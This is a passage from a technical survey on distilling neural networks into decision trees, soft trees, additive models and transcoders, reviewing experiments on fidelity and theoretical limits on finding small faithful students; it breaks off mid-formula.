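where f is the teacher, y runs over the possible answers and C stands for the limits at the node. If the teacher splits its answers evenly between two options, the impurity is 0.5. If it gives one of them 90% of the time, the impurity is 0.18. (The formula in the paper lacks the square, but without it the result would always be zero.)

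Bastani and colleagues also prove that the extracted tree converges as the number of samples grows. Let T* be the tree that the same step-by-step procedure would build if it knew the exact proportions at every node. For any share of inputs above zero, however small, the probability that the extracted tree disagrees with T* on less than that share approaches 1 as samples are added. The theorem does not limit how much T* itself differs from the teacher. More samples remove the errors that come from having too few examples, but they can't correct the errors of a tree that is too small to match its teacher.

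Bastani and colleagues limited every tree in their experiments to 31 nodes and compared their trees with others of the same size, fitted to the teacher's predictions on the original training inputs alone. The trees fitted with extra samples matched the teacher better on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. The only teacher they identify as a neural network classified wines by origin, using 13 features and 178 examples. Measured against the network's predictions, the tree's F1 score was 0.913 with the extra samples and 0.905 without them. For a random forest trained on the same wines, the scores were 0.938 and 0.890.

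The two trees differed most strikingly on a control task, in which a program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The tree with extra samples chose the same move as the original program 86.8% of the time, and the other tree 83.8%. But when Bastani and colleagues let the trees control the cart, the first earned a reward of 190 and the second only 35.6, compared with 200 for the original. One wrong move changes every situation that follows, so a three-point gap in fidelity can lead to a large difference in behavior.

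For the same task, a tree with only seven nodes still scored 152.3. It amounts to one rule: move right when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. The rule is lopsided, and after watching a simulation, Bastani and colleagues concluded that the cart tends to drift left at the start, so the program had little experience of moving right. A reader can use this tree to find a specific weakness in the original program in a few minutes.

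Their study of gender in predicted school grades shows that a feature missing from the student can still affect the teacher's predictions, because a small tree leaves out weak effects. They trained random forests on ten splits of the data and extracted a tree from each forest. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees, always at the fourth or fifth level. For those seven forests, the average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points on a 20-point scale. For the three forests whose trees did not include gender, the difference was still between 0.11 and 0.32 points.

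Bastani and colleagues used the wine trees to investigate why some of their neural networks did badly. Five of the ten networks had an F1 score of at least 0.955, and the other five scored 0.741 or below. The feature "chlorides" almost always appeared in the trees of the bad networks and never in those of the good ones. This is a useful clue, but the feature names are worth checking first, because the paper's cutoffs for alcohol run from 574 to 1,000, which cannot be percentages.

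### Ordinary trees for images and board games

All the tasks so far have at most a few dozen features, most of which mean something to a person. Liu and colleagues tried ordinary trees on inputs that suit neural networks better. Their teacher for handwritten digits had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights across the whole image, followed by two ordinary layers. Its dimensions imply about 3.3 million weights. Their teacher for Connect-4 had three hidden layers and predicted from a board position whether the first player would win, lose or draw.

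They fitted the trees to logits, so each digit image had ten targets. A single tree predicts all ten, so a reader follows one path to understand a prediction, instead of the ten paths that a separate tree for each logit would require. A single tree can also use the way logits rise and fall together, as when an image that resembles a 4 also resembles a 9.

The table shows the share of test examples that the trees classified correctly. The ordinary trees learned from the true labels, and their figure is for the better of two versions.

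| Depth | Digits, distilled | Digits, ordinary | Connect-4, distilled | Connect-4, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.2% | 68.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 84.5% | 73.4% | 70.4% |

The Connect-4 network was right 86.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues don't report fidelity, but the accuracy gap means the deepest tree disagreed with the network on at least 13% of positions. Even the remaining agreement overstates how much the tree learned, because a model that always predicts a first-player win would be right on 65.8% of the data. The network improves on that baseline by almost 21 points, while a tree with up to 1,024 leaves improves on it by less than 8.

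A better teacher does not help much either. In *Rectified Decision Trees*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) averaged soft targets for digits at each node to decide where to split. They compared three teachers: a plain network with two hidden layers, a small convolutional network called LeNet-5, and VGG-11, a much larger image network.

| | Plain network | LeNet-5 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 98.33% | 99.42% | 99.49% |
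| Student's accuracy | 88.21% | 88.57% | 88.53% |
| Nodes in the student | 5,361 | 5,173 | 5,803 |

An ordinary tree trained on the true labels reached 87.55% accuracy with 5,957 nodes. The soft targets made the tree a little smaller and more accurate, but it still had more than 5,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read from start to finish. A reader can still follow the path for a single image, which gives a list of pixels and cutoffs.

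Li and colleagues also introduced a way of producing soft targets that is risky for explanation. A teacher tends to be overconfident on its own training examples, so they divide the data into parts, train a forest on all parts but one, and use it to label the part left out. They do this for each part, so that every example gets a label from a model that never saw it, then repeat the process and average the labels. This probably does give better targets, but the student then describes the average behavior of many similar models, and the model someone wants explained may not be one of them.

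### Soft decision trees

Testing one pixel at a time is a poor way to recognize a digit, since a small shift of the image changes the result. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every test use the whole image. At each inner node i, the probability of taking the right branch is

p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i)).

Here x is the input, w_i is a list with one weight for each number in the input, and b_i is a constant. Frosst and Hinton call w_i a filter. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and a larger β pushes that probability closer to 0 or 1. For example, if the weighted sum plus the constant is 0.5, the probability of going right is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.88 when β is 4.

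As in NBDT, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

Each leaf ℓ holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers,

Q_k^ℓ = exp(φ_k^ℓ) / Σ_k' exp(φ_k'^ℓ),

where the φ are numbers that the tree learns in training. The input doesn't appear in this formula, so a leaf gives the same probabilities to every image that reaches it. Frosst and Hinton therefore call the leaves bigots and the whole model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots".

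The tree's answer can be either the average of all the leaves' probabilities, weighted by how likely the input is to reach each leaf, or the probabilities from the most likely leaf alone. Averaging is slightly more accurate, but every filter in the tree then contributes to every answer. Frosst and Hinton chose the most likely leaf so that an explanation needs only the filters on one path.

They train the tree by gradient descent, as one would a neural network. They fix its depth in advance and adjust all the filters and leaves together, whereas the usual tree algorithms choose one test at a time. The loss that their text describes is the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by the probability of reaching the leaf:

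L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ,

where P^ℓ(x) is the probability that x reaches leaf ℓ and T_k is the target probability of answer k. The formula printed in the paper is different. It has a further logarithm around the whole sum, and this can't be right, because the sum is negative and a negative number has no real logarithm.

For example, take a tree with one test, two leaves and two possible answers. The target is (0.9, 0.1), the first leaf holds (0.9, 0.1) and the second holds (0.2, 0.8). The cross-entropy is 0.33 for the first leaf and 1.47 for the second. If the input goes to the first leaf with probability 0.8, the loss is 0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 1.47, or about 0.55. Raising that probability to 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.38, so training adjusts the filter to raise it. Training also moves each leaf toward the targets of the inputs that reach it.

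On its own, this loss often produced trees that stopped improving. Some nodes sent nearly every input the same way, and at that point the gradient of σ is close to zero, so training could no longer correct them. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for unequal use of the two branches. For each node they compute the average probability of going right, giving more weight to inputs that are likely to reach the node:

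α_i = Σ_x P^i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P^i(x).

The penalty is then

C = −λ Σ_i [0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i)],

where λ sets its strength. A node that divides its inputs evenly adds 0.69λ, the lowest possible amount, and a node that sends 99% of them to the right adds 2.31λ.

An even split makes sense near the top of the tree but less so near the bottom, where a node may handle only two digits, one of them much more common than the other. Frosst and Hinton therefore halved the penalty with each level. Lower nodes also receive few examples in each round of training, which makes α_i unreliable, so they averaged it over more rounds for deeper nodes. Both changes improved accuracy considerably.

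| Data | Depth | Tree from true labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect-4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Capital letters, described by simple measurements | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

On digits, the distilled tree closes about half of the accuracy gap between the tree trained on true labels and the network. It is also far more accurate than Liu and colleagues' tree of the same depth, which reached 81.3%, although the two trees had different teachers. On letters, where the teacher was an ensemble of neural networks, distillation closes only about a sixth of the gap.

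All these figures are accuracies. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the error rates put bounds on it. For digits, the tree is wrong on 3.24% of the test images and the network on 0.79%, so they disagree on at least 2.45% and at most 4.03%, which puts fidelity between about 96.0% and 97.6%. For letters, the same calculation gives a range of 76.9% to 85.1%.

High fidelity on digits doesn't mean the tree repeats the network's mistakes. The network gets so few images wrong that the tree could give a different answer on all of them and still have a fidelity of about 96%. The true labels mixed into the digit targets add to this concern, although they suit Frosst and Hinton's purpose of using the tree in place of the network.

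### How much there is to read in a soft tree

Frosst and Hinton argue that one can understand a classification by simply looking at all the filters on the path to the leaf. In the digit tree of depth 8, a path has eight filters, each with one weight for each of the 784 pixels, so one explanation contains 8 × 784 = 6,272 weights. A full tree of this depth has 255 filters, or about 200,000 weights. By comparison, a path through Liu and colleagues' deepest tree consists of ten pixels and ten cutoffs.

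The filters are easier to understand than you might expect from these numbers, because you can display each one as an image, with bright areas for positive weights and dark areas for negative ones. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one of the lowest filters separates threes from eights, and its weights are concentrated in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In Connect-4, the first filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the center.

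Filters higher up in the digit tree are harder to interpret because they have to separate several digits from several others. An image of the filter shows which pixels push an input toward the right branch, but not why those pixels matter for that grouping. Each filter also adds up many small contributions, so two quite different inputs can get the same total.

The path shown may also not be very likely. If each of the eight tests favors its branch with a probability of 0.9, the chance of reaching the most likely leaf is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the explanation omits paths with a combined chance of 57%. Setting β higher reduces this problem by making the tests more decisive. Li and colleagues object that a soft tree is "more like a tree-shape DNN" (deep neural network) and consider it much less interpretable than a standard tree. This seems a fair description of the digit tree, although the filters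 near its leaves are easier to understand than most neurons.

### Additive models and their curves

When the inputs are named features, a reader may be more interested in the overall effect of each one than in the path of a single case. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted students of the form

F̂(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + ... + h_p(x_p)

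to networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. Here h_0 is a constant and h_i is a curve that shows how much feature i adds to the prediction at each of its values. Tan and colleagues chose the curves that minimize the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's, using logits for classification tasks. They built the curves in two ways, as smooth splines and as averages of many small trees. The trees followed sudden jumps better but gave slightly jagged curves, and the two versions were otherwise almost the same.

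The table gives results for the spline students. For bike rentals and loans, accuracy is measured by the typical error, so lower is better. For the other tasks, it is measured by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The last column gives the typical gap between the student's and the network's outputs, in logits for the last three tasks.

| Data | Examples | Curves | Network's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gap to the network |
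|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 17,000 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Loan risk scores | 42,506 | 22 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 1.71 |
| Magic | 19,000 | 10 | 94.1% | 90.6% | 1.75 |
| Pneumonia | 14,199 | 46 | 82.2% | 82.1% | 0.35 |
| FICO credit data | 9,861 | 24 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 0.14 |

Gaps in logits are easier to judge when converted to probabilities. If the network gives a case a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.14 would put the student at 53%, a gap of 0.35 at 59%, and a gap of 1.75 at 85%. The FICO and pneumonia students' predictions are therefore close to their networks' and about as accurate, while the Magic student's are often far from its network's. The bike student matches its network even worse, with an error against the network's predictions more than twice the network's own error against the true numbers.

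Other methods, such as partial dependence, also produce one curve per feature. Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value in every example, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values. On the loan data, predictions built from partial dependence curves differed from the network's by 3.85, more than twice the gap for the distilled student. A larger gap is expected because only distillation fits its curves to the network's predictions.

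Tan and colleagues also tested whether the curves describe the network or just the data. They generated data from a known formula and trained two networks on it, one large and one with only eight hidden neurons. The small network learned the formula poorly, with a typical error of 0.48 against 0.14 for the large one. Its student's curves were wrong in the same way, matching the formula's broad pattern but not its details. If the students had only recovered patterns in the data, their curves would have been the same for both networks.

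In another test, they added 1 to the number of rented bikes in the training data whenever the humidity was between 55 and 65, and trained a new network. The student's humidity curve had a bump of the right height in the right place. They also trained a network on pneumonia data in which doctors had replaced exact measurements, such as breathing rate, with a few broad ranges. The student received only the exact measurements, but its curves had steps at the boundaries of the doctors' ranges.

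Lenders expect some features to push a credit prediction in one direction only. Tan and colleagues checked the student's FICO curves for 16 of these features, and 15 went the expected way. The curve for the number of months since the applicant last opened an account rose when it should have fallen. To see whether the network itself behaved this way, they changed this feature in every example and recorded the network's outputs. For 70% of the examples, the prediction rose as the feature increased.

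The main weakness of additive students is that an effect can vanish from the curves. Tan and colleagues added the term x₁x₂ to their formula, with both features ranging evenly from −1 to 1. When x₂ is 0.8, this term adds 0.8 if x₁ is 1 and subtracts 0.8 if x₁ is −1. It contributes nothing on average, so the curve for x₂ didn't change. Other combined effects did not average out and bent the curves of the features involved. A reader can't tell from a bent curve whether the feature has this effect by itself or only in combination with another. The typical gap between student and network did rise from about 0.07 to 0.35, a sign that the student was missing something.

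*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), a later version of this work, compares four kinds of additive explanation and finds that each handles such combined effects differently. Trees and other students that represent combinations directly were often more faithful. But in a user study, people who work in machine learning made better use of the additive explanations.

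### Size of the teachers and kinds of data

Recent work on whole-model students has focused on making them more dependable. In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025), Lu and Lee say the main difficulty is keeping the tree's structure stable when the training data vary. They prove that a stable structure is possible under mild assumptions, and they tested a hybrid version of their tree, meant to be both simple and accurate, in simulations and on one real data set. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) tackles the same problem by generating more inputs until a statistical test clearly favors one structure.

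In this section's experiments, the largest teacher that a readable student came close to matching was Tan and colleagues' network, which had two layers of 512 neurons and a little under 300,000 weights. It used tabular medical and credit data with a few dozen named features. Trepan's trees and Bastani and colleagues' wine tree also came from tabular data, with smaller networks or far fewer examples.

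For images, the soft tree matched its network on at least 96% of digits, but each of its explanations has thousands of weights. The student of VGG-11, the largest teacher, had 5,803 nodes but still predicted a different digit from its teacher more than 10% of the time. None of the networks in these experiments is a language model.

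## Why the whole network is harder to distill than a part

Large networks are hard to distill whole for several reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, a bigger student helps if the first one was too small, but it may not help if training gets stuck.

### Functions that no small tree can express

Some functions that are easy for a network are impractical for a decision tree. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if the number of ones among k bits is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any bit changes the answer, so every path through the tree must test all k bits, and the tree needs 2^k leaves. That is 8 leaves for 3 bits, 1,024 for 10 and 1,048,576 for 20.

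A network with a single layer of k neurons is enough for the same job. Let s be the number of ones, and let r(z) be the function that returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. For three bits, the network computes

r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2),

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. Each further bit takes one more neuron, with an output weight of 2 or −2. For 20 bits, the network has 20 neurons and 440 weights and constants.

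A smaller tree doesn't approximate the network even roughly. If all combinations of bits are equally common, a leaf reached without testing every bit receives as many odd inputs as even ones, so its answer is right half the time. A tree with 1,000 leaves would agree with the 20-bit network on at most 50.05% of inputs.

Parity is the worst case. Boix-Adserà notes that any function of k yes-or-no features fits into a tree of depth k with 2^k leaves, one for each combination of answers. Most functions people care about are probably much easier to fit, since a lender's decision, for example, doesn't reverse with every change to an application. But digit recognition poses some of the same difficulty. Trees that test one pixel at a time did much worse on it than Frosst and Hinton's soft tree.

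### Starting from pixels and words

If the tests in the parity tree can use the number of ones instead of single bits, the tree needs only 21 leaves, one for each possible count, and at most five tests on any path.

A student of one part can often use features that the earlier layers have already computed. The trees for OthelloGPT's neurons could stay within four tests because they tested who owned each square, whereas the network receives only a list of moves. A student of the whole network would have to compute which discs had changed color before it could apply any rule about the board.

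In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into thousands of simple pieces. Two pieces in the second attention layer together detect the word "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". One responds to "it" and the other to the verbs, so the rule has two conditions. A decision tree that tests raw tokens would need many more, because "it" has four versions, with or without a capital letter and with or without a space in front. With five verbs there are 20 pairs, and the tree would have to look for each pair at every position in the text.

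An experiment on an image transformer also suggests that the earliest steps are difficult to replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced the MLPs in only the last two or five layers, but declined when they replaced the MLPs in all layers, for all tokens. The paper attributes the decline to the early processing of image patches. This is only suggestive, because replacing every layer also gives errors more chances to build up.

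### Finding a small tree that exists

Suppose a small tree does match the network. Someone still has to find it. Boix-Adserà defines this task as PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let F be a class of possible teachers and G a class of permitted students, such as all trees with at most 15 tests. An algorithm receives the teacher f and n inputs drawn at random from a distribution D, and it returns a student g. It succeeds at distilling F into G, with error ε and failure rate δ, if

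Pr[error(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for every teacher in F and every distribution D. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, the student has to agree with the teacher on at least 99% of inputs, and the procedure has to achieve this at least 95% of the time. The algorithm knows D only through the sample.

The definition adapts an older one, PAC-learning, in which the algorithm gets only the correct answers for the sampled inputs. A distillation algorithm gets the whole teacher, including its weights. Distillation therefore can't be harder than learning, because, as *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out, one can always run the teacher and pass its answers to a learning algorithm.

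Being able to run the teacher sometimes makes distillation much faster. Suppose a network has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, but its answer depends on only 5 of them. Researchers conjecture that finding those 5 from noisy examples takes on the order of 1,000⁵ steps, or a million billion. Someone who can run the network could instead take two inputs with different answers, switch half of the features that differ between them, and see whether the answer changes. This shows which half to search next, and about ten runs are enough to find one relevant feature. Boix-Adserà uses an earlier result of this kind to show that black-box access is enough to distill such networks efficiently. The method works better for a neuron that depends on a few features than for a whole network that uses most of its inputs.

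In general, black-box access does not make it easy to find a small decision tree that matches a function. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that even when a small tree can represent the function exactly, finding a tree of that size is NP-hard. This holds even if the algorithm can run the function on any input and the tree may get a small fixed share of inputs wrong. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such an algorithm would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one.

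Their proof starts from a known hard problem about graphs, which are sets of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A vertex cover is a set of points that touches every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues turn a graph into a function as follows:

1. Give the function one input bit for each of the graph's n points.
2. Let the answer be 1 only when exactly two bits are on and an edge joins those two points.
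3. Add ℓ further blocks of n bits, which make the size of the smallest tree depend more strongly on the size of the smallest cover.

If the graph has n points and m edges and its smallest cover has k points, the size of the smallest tree for the final function is between (ℓ + 1)(k + m) and (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn. For a graph with 10 points and 15 edges, with ℓ set to 200, the smallest tree's size is at most 4,371 if the smallest cover has 6 points and at least 4,422 if it has 7. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest tree could therefore quickly tell which size the cover is. A further step in the proof extends this from trees that match the function exactly to trees that make some errors.

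Running the function doesn't help, because anyone who has the graph can already work out the answer for any input from its list of edges. The problem stays just as hard when the algorithm receives a full description of the function, even as a larger decision tree. Access to a network's internals is therefore not enough by itself to make distillation fast. The method in the next section is fast only under an extra assumption about the network's activations.

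*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness result to algorithms that may return a larger tree, as long as its size is within a constant factor of the smallest.

These theorems concern the worst case. Assuming that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly, as most researchers believe, they rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work for every function and every distribution. They don't show that the networks people train are hard cases. The difficulty also depends heavily on the distribution. Koch and colleagues contrast their theorem with a 2022 algorithm that runs in almost polynomial time when all combinations of input bits are equally likely. Real loan applications and photographs don't follow that distribution, but they aren't chosen to make the problem hard either.

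Short rules are also easier to find by exhaustive search. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 20,000 combinations of up to two conditions, which a computer can check in moments, but about 2.5 billion combinations of up to five. If a neuron follows a two-condition rule, the theoretical hardness of finding trees matters little.

### Training that misses the solution

Stanton and colleagues tested whether a large neural network, which has far more capacity than a readable tree, can easily copy a teacher. They gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so a student with the teacher's weights would copy it perfectly.

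Their small digit-reading network passed this test, with over 99% agreement. Stanton and colleagues had much less success with ResNet-56, a 56-layer network that classifies photographs. The student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of the CIFAR-100 test images, even with the largest transfer set in that experiment.

They tested the possible explanations one at a time. Lack of capacity could not explain the gap when the student and teacher had the same architecture, and a larger student hardly helped when the teacher was an ensemble. They found similar gaps with another type of image network, with the much larger ImageNet collection, and with film reviews instead of images. Better inputs helped only slightly. When a student learned from an ensemble of five networks, ordinary flipping and cropping of the images gave 84.5% agreement, and the best other method gave 86%.

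Stanton and colleagues then checked whether the student matched the teacher on the images it was trained on. They used a smaller network, ResNet-20, again as both teacher and student. The two agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes, far more than usual. A different training algorithm, Adam, did worse. The student was evidently not fitting its targets, so its poor results on new images are to be expected.

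The most revealing test started the student partway to the known solution. Stanton and colleagues set its initial weights to

λ × (teacher's weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights).

With λ at 0.25 or below, training converged to weights that disagreed substantially with the teacher. With λ at 0.375 or above, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Weights that matched the teacher existed, but ordinary training reached them only when it started nearby. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights didn't help. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for a student with its own random start.

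Even these percentages may overstate how much the student learned from its particular teacher. Two models that are both usually right will often agree, whether or not one has learned from the other. If one is right on 75% of inputs and the other on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also distilled students from separately trained teachers and compared these students with the original teacher. They often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

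*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later found the same shortfall in self-distillation, where the teacher and student have the same design. Fidelity was always below 100%, although students with higher fidelity tended to gain more accuracy from distillation.

Training can work better when the student also learns from part of the teacher. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) analyzes networks that compute the parity of a few bits hidden among many irrelevant ones. The student first learns from the teacher's first layer, whose weights indicate which bits matter, and then learns to match the teacher's output. This takes far fewer examples than training the entire student from scratch, but unlike methods that only match outputs, it requires access to the teacher's internals.

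All these students are neural networks trained by small adjustments to their weights, which can miss the best student. Greedy tree algorithms can miss it too. A linear map fitted to one layer avoids this problem because least squares directly computes the map with the lowest squared error.

### The same gap in language models

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) looks for the same gap between accuracy and fidelity in language models. The students were Qwen and LLaMA models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the teachers were larger models from the same families. The paper compares three distillation methods with ordinary fine-tuning on 19 tasks in math, common sense and instruction following.

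Distillation raised average performance on the math tasks by 10.4% for the smallest Qwen student but by only 0.2% for the largest. To see whether the students were also copying their teachers, Ramesh and colleagues measured agreement, the share of questions on which teacher and student gave the same final answer, and reasoning fidelity, the overlap in wording between their written solutions.

Neither measure reliably correlated with better performance. Students with higher agreement did significantly worse on two of the six math tests, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.37, and agreement had no significant relationship with performance on the other four. The correlation between reasoning fidelity and performance was 0.01 on GSM8K, the set of school math problems. But the students did depend on the teacher's signal. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the teacher's logits,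 one student's math score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

It isn't entirely clear what these correlations measure. Ramesh and colleagues call one of the variables "performance", but they also report that larger students score lower on it, which makes sense only if the variable is the gain from distillation. A student that already matched its teacher's predictions might have little to gain, so a negative correlation would not be very surprising.

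The study is also weaker evidence of a training failure than Stanton and colleagues' experiments. The students were smaller than their teachers, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so a student may have lacked the capacity to match its teacher. Similar wording is also an imperfect sign of similar reasoning, although a second measure based on meaning gave nearly the same ranking.

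The study shows that a student can become much more accurate without closely copying the teacher's reasoning. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that, for the same reason, a good score should not by default count as evidence of successful distillation.

### More kinds of input to cover

A description of one neuron has to cover only the features that affect it. If a neuron in OthelloGPT depends on five squares, and each can be "mine", "theirs" or "empty", there are 3⁵ = 243 cases. The whole board has 3⁶⁴ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁰. Most can't occur in a game, but far too many remain to list. A student of the whole network has to match its predictions on every kind of position that comes up, and different kinds can involve quite different rules.

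Stanton and colleagues found that a student has more trouble matching its teacher on a more varied transfer set, even when the two have the same architecture. With the usual flipped and cropped photographs, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher almost perfectly on the transfer set. When they added 50,000 generated images, agreement on the enlarged set was 95%. Agreement fell to between 80% and 90% when they rotated the photographs, turned them upside down or changed their colors, and to 60% when they did all three.

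One reason is that the teacher's predictions are less certain on images unlike those it was trained on. Its probabilities are spread over more answers, so the student has to reproduce finer differences. But a narrow transfer set leaves the student's behavior on other images undetermined. The student trained with all three changes had the lowest agreement with the teacher on its own transfer set, yet it matched the teacher on ordinary test images better than some students with higher transfer-set agreement.

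### How few examples a perfect match needs

With so many possible inputs, one might expect distillation to need an enormous transfer set. Boix-Adserà proves that it doesn't, provided that perfect distillation is possible. This means that some algorithm can bring the student as close to the teacher as anyone likes, with any desired confidence, without enlarging the class of students. The number of inputs needed is then at most

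log(1/δ) / ε,

rounded up. For 1% error and 95% confidence, this is log(20)/0.01, or about 300 inputs. The number doesn't depend on the size of the teacher or the student.

The proof works for any set of inputs that one can put in a numbered list, even an endless one:

1. Arrange the inputs in a series of finite sets, each containing the one before it.
2. For each set, there is a student that agrees with the teacher on every input in the set. Otherwise perfect distillation would be impossible.
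3. Draw n inputs at random and find the smallest set that contains them all.
4. Return the student that belongs to this set.

The student can be wrong only on inputs outside the set. If more than 1% of inputs were outside it, the chance that all 300 random draws fell inside would be less than 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

This proof gives no efficient algorithm, because the second step shows only that a suitable student exists. Finding it could require checking a huge number of trees against the teacher, each on a huge number of inputs. The proof also doesn't show that a tree fitted to 300 examples will be accurate. The student in the proof agrees with the teacher on a whole set that may contain billions of inputs, and the 300 draws only determine how large that set has to be.

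The number of examples the theorem requires falls to zero when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images of a fixed size. If perfect distillation is possible, some student in the class behaves identically to the teacher, and the algorithm already has the teacher. It only has to rewrite the teacher as a tree, but that step can be too slow.

The guarantee fails when no student in the class can match the teacher, which is usually the case when distilling a large network into a small tree. The best one can do then is find a student nearly as good as the best in the class. Boix-Adserà calls this agnostic distillation, and it can require very many examples.

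His example has a teacher that always answers 0. The inputs come in m pairs, and every student wrongly answers 1 on one member of each pair. The best student errs on the rarer member of each pair, so the algorithm has to learn which member is rarer for many pairs. Finding a student within ε of the best, with 99% confidence, takes at least m/(20,000ε²) examples for ε up to 1%. With 20-bit inputs there are 524,288 pairs, and at an ε of 1% the bound is about 262,000 examples instead of a few hundred. For some classes with infinitely many inputs, no finite number of examples is enough.

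The teacher in this example is about as simple as possible. The difficulty comes entirely from choosing among flawed students, which requires knowing how common each flaw would be in practice.

### Assembling a whole from distilled parts

Even if the parts of a network are easier to distill than the whole, small errors can add up when each part is distilled separately and the students are combined. Suppose a network has 24 parts, and each part's student is right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any single error makes the final answer wrong, the combined student is right only 0.99²⁴ of the time, or about 79%. For it to be right 99% of the time under the same assumptions, each part's student would have to be right about 99.96% of the time.

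The students' errors may not be independent. The whole is right 99% of the time if all 24 students fail on the same difficult 1% of inputs, but only 76% of the time if no two fail on the same input. It can do even worse because an early error changes the inputs to later students. Those inputs may be unlike any the students were trained on, leading them to make more errors than they did when tested separately.

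A neuron's activation can be slightly wrong without changing the network's final answer, and later layers sometimes correct earlier errors. Some transformers keep working after a whole layer is removed, so they clearly tolerate some errors.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how errors combine in their four-layer language model. They trained a transcoder to replace each MLP while the rest of the network stayed intact. The original model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, was 2.71. Replacing one MLP raised the loss by about 0.13 to 0.19 on average. If these increases added up, replacing all four MLPs would raise the loss by 0.52 to 0.76. The actual increase was somewhat larger, between 0.56 and 0.99.

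Training the transcoders together gave better results, but for a troubling reason. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one group on activations from the original network and another on activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. They tested each group on both kinds of activations.

| Inputs used in training | Best result: increase in loss with the same kind of input | Increase in loss with the other kind |
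|---|---|---|
| From the original network | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| With earlier transcoders' errors | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

A transcoder that reproduced its MLP exactly would do equally well in either test. These transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, so the group matched the network even though the individual transcoders were poor copies of their MLPs. The best figure, 0.18, also requires the original network to run alongside the transcoders and supply their inputs, so it doesn't come from a complete replacement.

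Bushnaq and colleagues' own method avoids much of this problem. It splits the original weights into pieces that add up to the original and keeps only the pieces that matter for each token, instead of training new MLPs. Reducing all four MLPs this way raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42, whichever kind of input they received. When they applied the method to the attention layers as well, the model used about 205 of its roughly 10,000 active pieces per token. Its loss was then 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

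A similar test worked surprisingly well on FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images from text. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied with transcoders, and the new images kept the overall composition, object placement and style. They differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Many of the transcoders' errors evidently didn't affect the general look of an image, but they would matter to someone studying how the model draws fine detail. The experiment also kept the original attention layers, so it replaced only part of the network.

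## Using the network's internal activations to extract a tree or a program

Simple models that imitate a whole network, such as Craven and Shavlik's trees, usually learn only from its outputs. Anyone with access to the network can also examine its weights and activations. How much this helps depends on the function the network computes. For some functions, the outputs are enough to extract a tree or program.

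### Functions of a few features

Suppose a network takes d yes-or-no features, but its answer depends on only k of them. Under the conjecture mentioned earlier, learning such a function from noisy examples takes about d^k steps. With 100 features, 5 of which matter, this comes to 100⁵, or 10 billion. Someone who can run a network that has already learned the function needs only on the order of

k log d + 2^k

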